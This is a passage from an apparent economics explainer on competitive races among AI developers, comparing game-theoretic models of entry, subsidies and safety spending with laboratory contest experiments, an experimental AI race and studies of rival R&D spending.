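The result depends heavily on the assumption that only the most reckless developer affects the danger. Under that assumption, a newcomer that matches the others adds no danger, whereas in the example with separate safety spending, every new system was another possible source of disaster. The risk may depend only on the most capable system if the danger is that capability crosses some threshold. But if accidents can happen independently at each developer, more developers mean more chances for one to occur.

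Polborn notes, however, that a developer without competitors would choose a safer level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that can each stop permanently, the hazard also depends only on the more advanced firm, and the two always carry the technology at least as far as one firm would on its own. A rival's progress increases the proportional gain from a firm's own progress or leaves it unchanged, so the last firm still racing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist.

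*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, assumes that only the winning team's system can cause a disaster, whereas in Polborn's model a team that falls behind can also be a threat. Teams give up safety to improve their chance of finishing first. In this model, extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

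*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares firms' decisions about when to deploy AI under competition with the decisions that would maximise their joint profit. Under competition, a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. But firms may also delay entry to learn from rivals' experiments at no risk to themselves, and then too few enter. Whether a new deployment adds to the danger or helps other firms avoid it depends on how much firms can learn from a failure that is not itself catastrophic.

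| Model | What developers choose | Substitutes or complements | Effect of entry on speed | Effect of entry on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-hazard contest | Effort | Substitutes, if three or more are equal | Rises | Rises |
| The same, with safety spending that protects everyone | Effort and safety | Substitutes in effort, if three or more are equal | Rises | No change |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Split of a budget between speed and safety | Complements: rivals follow a credible slowdown | Total speed rises, with industry resources fixed | Rises |
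| Gan | Share of compute for capability research | Either, depending on the prize relative to the stake | Rises until it reaches the limit, but can fall if each developer brings its own hazard | Rises in the calculated cases |
| Polborn | How loosely to restrict the technology | Complements: the careful gain by matching the most reckless | Recklessness falls or stays the same after the second developer | Falls or stays the same after the second developer |
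| Fudenberg and Koh | When to stop for good | Complements | A second firm never makes the technology stop earlier | A second firm never lowers it |

Knowing whether efforts are substitutes or complements is not enough to predict how entry affects risk. Efforts are complements in both Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and Polborn's, but entry raises risk in one and lowers it in the other. The models differ in how they combine developers' choices into a single probability of disaster, and in whether safety competes with speed for resources.

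### Which developer to subsidise

In the basic contest, a per-unit subsidy has the same effect on total effort whichever developer receives it, as long as nobody drops out, but the choice of recipient can matter a great deal for danger. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a Tullock contest in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe. A disaster harms every developer and cancels the prize.

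Their results come from solving the game by computer for many combinations of parameters, mostly with two developers, so they are regularities, not theorems. One applies when developers are identical and performance and safety each rise with the square root of the compute spent on it. Making compute more expensive for everyone then lowers the probability of a disaster if a 1 per cent improvement in performance reduces safety by more than 1 per cent, and raises it if safety falls by less.

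Suppose a developer doubles the compute it uses for both performance and safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16 per cent if each 1 per cent of extra performance reduces safety by 1.5 per cent, but rise by about 19 per cent if it reduces safety by only 0.5 per cent. Cheaper chips speed up the race in both cases, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on how quickly safety problems grow with capability.

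A subsidy to one developer can increase danger when it is small and reduce it when it is large. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can hardly compete with the recipient, which can then concentrate on safety. They note that this result would not strictly hold if developers also wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake.

A moderate subsidy is often best given to the developer that is already better at turning compute into performance. When performance makes safety much harder, helping the laggard narrows the gap, and both developers cut corners on safety. Helping the leader relieves some of the pressure on it. If performance makes safety only slightly harder, or even easier, helping the laggard can be better, at least when either developer's system could cause a disaster. When the conflict between performance and safety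 is severe, it is safest to offer no moderate subsidy.

Jensen and colleagues find that a government should subsidize the more safety-conscious developer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer believes safety is far easier than it is. When their beliefs differ less, the same subsidy may do more good if it goes to the less cautious developer, because the cautious one will keep much of its safety spending even under pressure, while its rival will give up more safety to keep pace.

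## Is there evidence that developers respond to rivals in this way?

There is little direct evidence on how AI developers respond to one another's effort. The closest tests come from laboratory contests and other industries that invest heavily in research. In the laboratory, total effort rises with the number of players, as the theory predicts, but players cut their own effort much less than predicted. Studies of research spending in those industries have found at most a weak response to rivals. AI developers' budgets have risen together, but they would have done so whether efforts were substitutes or complements.

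### Contests with two, four and nine players

Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, had people play the basic Tullock contest in groups of two, four or nine. In each of ten rounds, every participant received 1,200 tokens, chose how many to spend on competing for a prize of 1,000 tokens, and kept the rest. Participants joined a new random group each round and learned how much the others in their group had spent in total. One randomly chosen round counted for payment, at 100 tokens to the dollar.

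| Players | Predicted effort of each | Actual effort of each | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 500 | 662 |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 750 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 889 | 2,934 |

Total effort rises with the number of players. The theory also predicts that each player will do less in a larger group, but average effort did not differ significantly between group sizes. If five players left a group of nine, the theory predicts that the remaining four would offset 72 per cent of the lost effort. In the experiment, the average player in a group of four spent slightly less than one in a group of nine, so there was no offset. For a drop from four players to two, the predicted offset is 33 per cent and the observed offset is 10 per cent.

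These comparisons are rough because nobody in the experiment saw a rival arrive or leave, and each group size had only three sessions. Average effort ranged from 251 to 380 across the three nine-player sessions.

The rise in total effort also supports the theory only weakly, because it would occur even if people ignored their rivals. If everyone spent 300 tokens whatever the size of the group, each new player would add 300 to the total. Testing the theory requires looking at how individuals change their effort.

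Overspending is usual in experiments on Tullock contests and common in those on all-pay auctions with more than two players, but it doesn't always occur in two-player auctions. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) reviews this literature, including studies that vary the number of players and how unequal they are.

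The groups of four and nine spent more than the prize was worth, which cannot happen in equilibrium. Compared with spending nothing, players lost an average of about 215 tokens each in groups of nine and about 50 in groups of four.

Moderate overspending by rivals also increases how much a player is predicted to offset one rival's slowdown. In a group of four at the predicted equilibrium, a player's best reply falls by 0.33 for each extra unit that rivals spend. If the three rivals each spend 300, it falls by 0.47, so efforts are stronger substitutes. Extreme overspending removes the offset. In a group of nine, if eight rivals each spend 326, their total is 2,608 and the ninth player's best reply is zero. It would still be zero if one rival stopped spending altogether.

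People might learn to spend less with practice. Lim and colleagues find weak evidence of this in groups of nine. Their regression gives an average effort of 345 in the first round and 307 in the tenth. At that pace, players would need about 50 more rounds to reach the predicted 99. AI developers have far fewer chances to learn, since each large data centre takes years to plan and build.

### Did players move towards their best replies?

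Lim and colleagues also checked whether participants moved towards the best reply to their rivals' effort in the previous round. Participants kept the same effort a little under 40 per cent of the time. When they changed it, they moved towards the best reply in 65 per cent of cases in groups of two, 58 per cent in groups of four and 49 per cent in groups of nine. Lim and colleagues conclude that learning is harder in larger groups.

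Even the 65 per cent may be weak evidence of learning, however. Someone who picks a new amount at random each round will often move towards the best reply by accident, because a lower choice usually follows an unusually high one. If the best reply is higher than a fifth of this person's choices and lower than the rest, they will move towards it 66 per cent of the time. If the best reply is zero, as it usually was in groups of nine, they will do so 50 per cent of the time. Random choice could therefore produce much the same pattern.

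Lim and colleagues favour an explanation for overspending that also involves randomness. In their models, people choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, but not always. Someone who chose entirely at random would spend 600 tokens on average, however many rivals they had. Actual spending fell between this average and the theoretical prediction, and the estimated randomness was greater in larger groups. An AI developer has analysts and a board to check its budget, which should make its choices less random than a student's. But it does not know the value of the prize or its chance of winning, whereas the participants knew the prize and the formula for winning it.

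Some earlier experiments did find that people cut back when they faced more rivals. Lisa Anderson and Sarah Stafford asked each participant to choose an effort level for six contests. Effort was generally lower with more opponents, although average effort was higher in five-player contests than in two- or four-player ones. John Morgan and co-authors let people choose between entering a contest and taking a fixed payment, and also found that individual effort generally fell as more people entered. In both experiments, each person faced or considered several group sizes, which Lim and colleagues suggest draws attention to the number of rivals. In their own experiment, each participant's group size stayed the same.

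AI developers see rivals enter and leave, so the earlier experiments are closer to their situation in this respect. The offset after an entry or exit is therefore probably greater than zero, but the laboratory evidence gives no reason to expect it to be as large as the basic contest model predicts.

Experiments also suggest that people's budgets affect how much they spend. In theory, a player's budget in a Tullock contest should matter only if it is too small to pay for the best reply. Yet Lim and colleagues report that participants in other studies spent less when their endowment was smaller than the prize, even if it was still large. A fixed grant to an AI developer might therefore raise its effort in practice.

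Less is known about unequal players. In an experiment by Sunde and co-authors on contests with several stages, theory predicted that high-cost players would spend less against a stronger opponent than against an equal one. They did not spend less, and sometimes they spent more. If laggards in an AI race behaved like this, a leader's advantage would discourage them less, and raise total effort more, than the theory predicts.

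### An experimental AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people respond to a rival's choices and position during a race. They paired participants recruited online, and each person played a company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

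A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. If the two companies were level, they split the prize. The companies also earned small payoffs in each round.

| Choice | Payoff if the rival chooses Safe | Payoff if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
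| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only the winner of a race risked a setback, in which they would lose everything they had earned in the race but the loser would not be harmed. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

Choosing Unsafe adds 1.4 to a participant's payoff for the round whatever the rival does. The choices are therefore neither substitutes nor complements in their immediate payoffs, and a rival's choice can matter only through the final prize or later rounds. The prize always goes to whoever is ahead, as in an all-pay auction, so a tiny lead can greatly increase a participant's payoff. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always chooses Safe. A participant who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59, while one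 who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and has an expected payoff of 99.

Excluding the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels of risk and found no difference between them. They added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Participants in that treatment chose Unsafe significantly more often, but about 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment. The differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other personal characteristics.

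The rival's last choice was a better predictor. In a regression that controls for a participant's own last choice and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. A participant who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, this result suggests that participants tended to match their rivals, as they would if efforts were complements.

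The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows some pairs to be more inclined towards Unsafe than others throughout the race. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the estimated effect of the rival's choice is less than half as large in this analysis as in the main regression, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, neither analysis establishes a causal effect, because both players' choices depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

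Participants may also match a rival's speed even when it doesn't make their own speed more valuable. In repeated games, people often copy their opponent's last move to punish aggression or reward restraint. A participant might respond to Unsafe with Unsafe for this reason, even though the immediate gain from choosing Unsafe is 1.4 whatever the rival does. A Tullock contest happens only once, so players cannot punish or reward earlier moves.

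### Leaders and laggards

The experiment gives mixed evidence on the effect of falling behind, which the title of its report mentions. In the simpler regressions, participants who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect is not significant at the usual level. The effect changes direction in the fullest regression, which allows the effect of position to vary with both players' last choices.

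| Participant's last choice | Rival's last choice | Odds of choosing Unsafe, multiplied for each extra step ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.92 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.23 |

After two Safe choices, a participant who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe than one who was ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han emphasise this pattern, but it only just reaches statistical significance. After choosing Unsafe, participants who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

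The effect of being ahead is hard to isolate, partly because people get ahead by choosing Unsafe. A participant with a strong taste for speed will tend to be in front and keep choosing Unsafe, which could hide a real tendency for leaders to relax. Participants' first-round choices partly indicate this taste, and adding them to the simpler regression shrinks the apparent effect of being ahead by about 40 per cent. A better test would give randomly chosen participants a head start and then compare their choices with their rivals'.

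The experiment cannot directly test whether a dominant player responds to its rival in the opposite way from a weaker one, as in the Tullock contest, because choosing Unsafe changes a participant's speed, income and risk at the same time. Participants also always play in pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether adding a third player would raise total effort, or whether the others would make up for the lost effort if one paused.

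### Research spending in other industries

In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson looked for evidence that drug companies race one another. They used internal data from ten large firms, broken down by research programme, to compare what a firm spent in one area of medicine with what its rivals spent in the same area. A scientific discovery may lead all firms to spend more on an area, so they controlled for changes in scientific opportunity that affected every firm. With those controls, rivals' investments were only weakly correlated. They also found that a firm's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well, which suggests that firms learned from one another.

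This method works only if it removes every influence that rivals share. Any that remain would make rivals' spending look more positively related than it is, so firms could be cutting back modestly when rivals spend more even if the measured correlation is weak. Drug research is also less winner-take-all than a race to build the first highly capable AI system, because several drugs for the same disease can all make money.

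In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured how closely each pair of firms in a large American sample overlapped in technology and in product markets. US federal and state tax credits for research changed over the period they studied, lowering the cost of research more for some firms than for others. Bloom and his co-authors used this variation to isolate changes in rivals' research spending that did not come from a shared discovery or a boom in demand.

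One study found that research by a firm's product-market rivals reduced the firm's market value. The effect of rivals' research on the firm's own research spending was less clear, but the evidence pointed more towards complements than substitutes. These estimates are averages across many industries, and in most of them firms are not racing for a single prize. For studying AI, the method is more useful than the estimates because it shows how to separate a firm's response to its rivals from its response to conditions that affect them all.

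### Why AI developers' budgets rise together

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American systems and seemed to have cost much less to build. On 24 January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta planned to invest $60 billion to $65 billion that year. A week after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. In early February, Alphabet announced that it planned to invest about $75 billion. It may look as if DeepSeek's success provoked the others to do more.

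The timing casts doubt on this explanation for the budgets. Meta announced its plan four days after R1's release, too soon to have drawn up a plan of that size from scratch. Microsoft had said on 3 January, before the release, that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. Altman's remark is better evidence of a response to DeepSeek, but it concerns when OpenAI would release its models, not how much effort it would put into building them.

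R1 also changed more than the amount of competition. It was evidence that developers could train capable models more cheaply, which would lower the cost of effort for all of them. It may also have convinced some governments and investors that the prize was larger or closer than they had thought. Either change would lead every developer to do more, even if each tends to do less when its rivals do more.

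The running example shows how misleading such a pattern can be. Each of the three equal developers would cut its effort by about a quarter of a unit for every unit its rivals added, if nothing else changed. But if the prize rises from 100 to 150, each raises its effort from 22.2 to 33.3. An observer who saw only the efforts would find that each developer added 11.1 while its two rivals together added 22.2, and might wrongly conclude that a developer adds half a unit for every unit its rivals add.

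A shortage of chips can have the opposite effect, making efforts look like strategic substitutes when they aren't. If one developer buys most of a year's supply, another may have to spend less than it wanted to. The second developer's effort then falls as the first's rises, possibly for reasons unrelated to its chance of winning. An estimate from a year when chips were scarce would therefore be a poor guide to a year when they were plentiful.

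Voluntary pauses are also hard to interpret. A developer that pauses after a safety incident shows its rivals that the technology may be more dangerous than they thought. If they slow down too, they may be responding to the incident rather than the pause. They might also expect new regulation or face pressure from their own staff. A rival's public support for slowing down is not evidence that its effort has fallen, since it can say this without changing its budget.

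### Isolating the response to a rival

Measuring how developers respond to one another requires a shock that changes one developer's costs but not the prize or the other developers' costs. Suppose a local subsidy lowers developer 1's unit cost from 1 to 0.9 in the three-way contest for a prize of 100. Developer 1's effort rises from 22.2 to 26.2, and each rival's effort falls from 22.2 to 21.4. The combined effort of developer 2's rivals has therefore risen by 3.1, while developer 2's own effort has fallen by 0.8. Dividing the change in developer 2's effort by the change in its rivals' effort gives a slope of −0.26, close to the true value of −0.25 for a very small change.

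Dividing developer 2's cut by developer 1's increase of 3.9 instead gives −0.21, because developer 3 has also cut its effort and left developer 2 with less to respond to. Both numbers can be useful, but only the earlier one is the slope of a best reply.

A delay in connecting one developer's data centre to the electricity grid, or a change in a state's taxes on data centres, might serve as such a shock. It would have to be unexpected and specific to one developer. A delay that freed chips for rivals would not be specific, because it would also lower the rivals' costs. Export controls are less suitable, because they can change chip prices elsewhere and how much governments value the prize.

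Even with a clean shock, it would be hard to estimate how developers respond to rivals. There are few frontier developers, so one unusual response could determine the result. They commit to large projects years in advance, so a rival might not respond until other things had changed. Their published accounts also combine training costs with the cost of serving customers, so an increase in total spending may only reflect more users.

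The slope will probably differ between developers too, since a dominant developer responds in the opposite direction from the others. Averaging their responses could give a slope near zero even if every developer responded as predicted. Estimating the dominant developer's response separately would therefore be more informative. If it sped up and the others slowed down after the same shock to another developer, neither random choice nor a common rise in demand would easily explain the difference.
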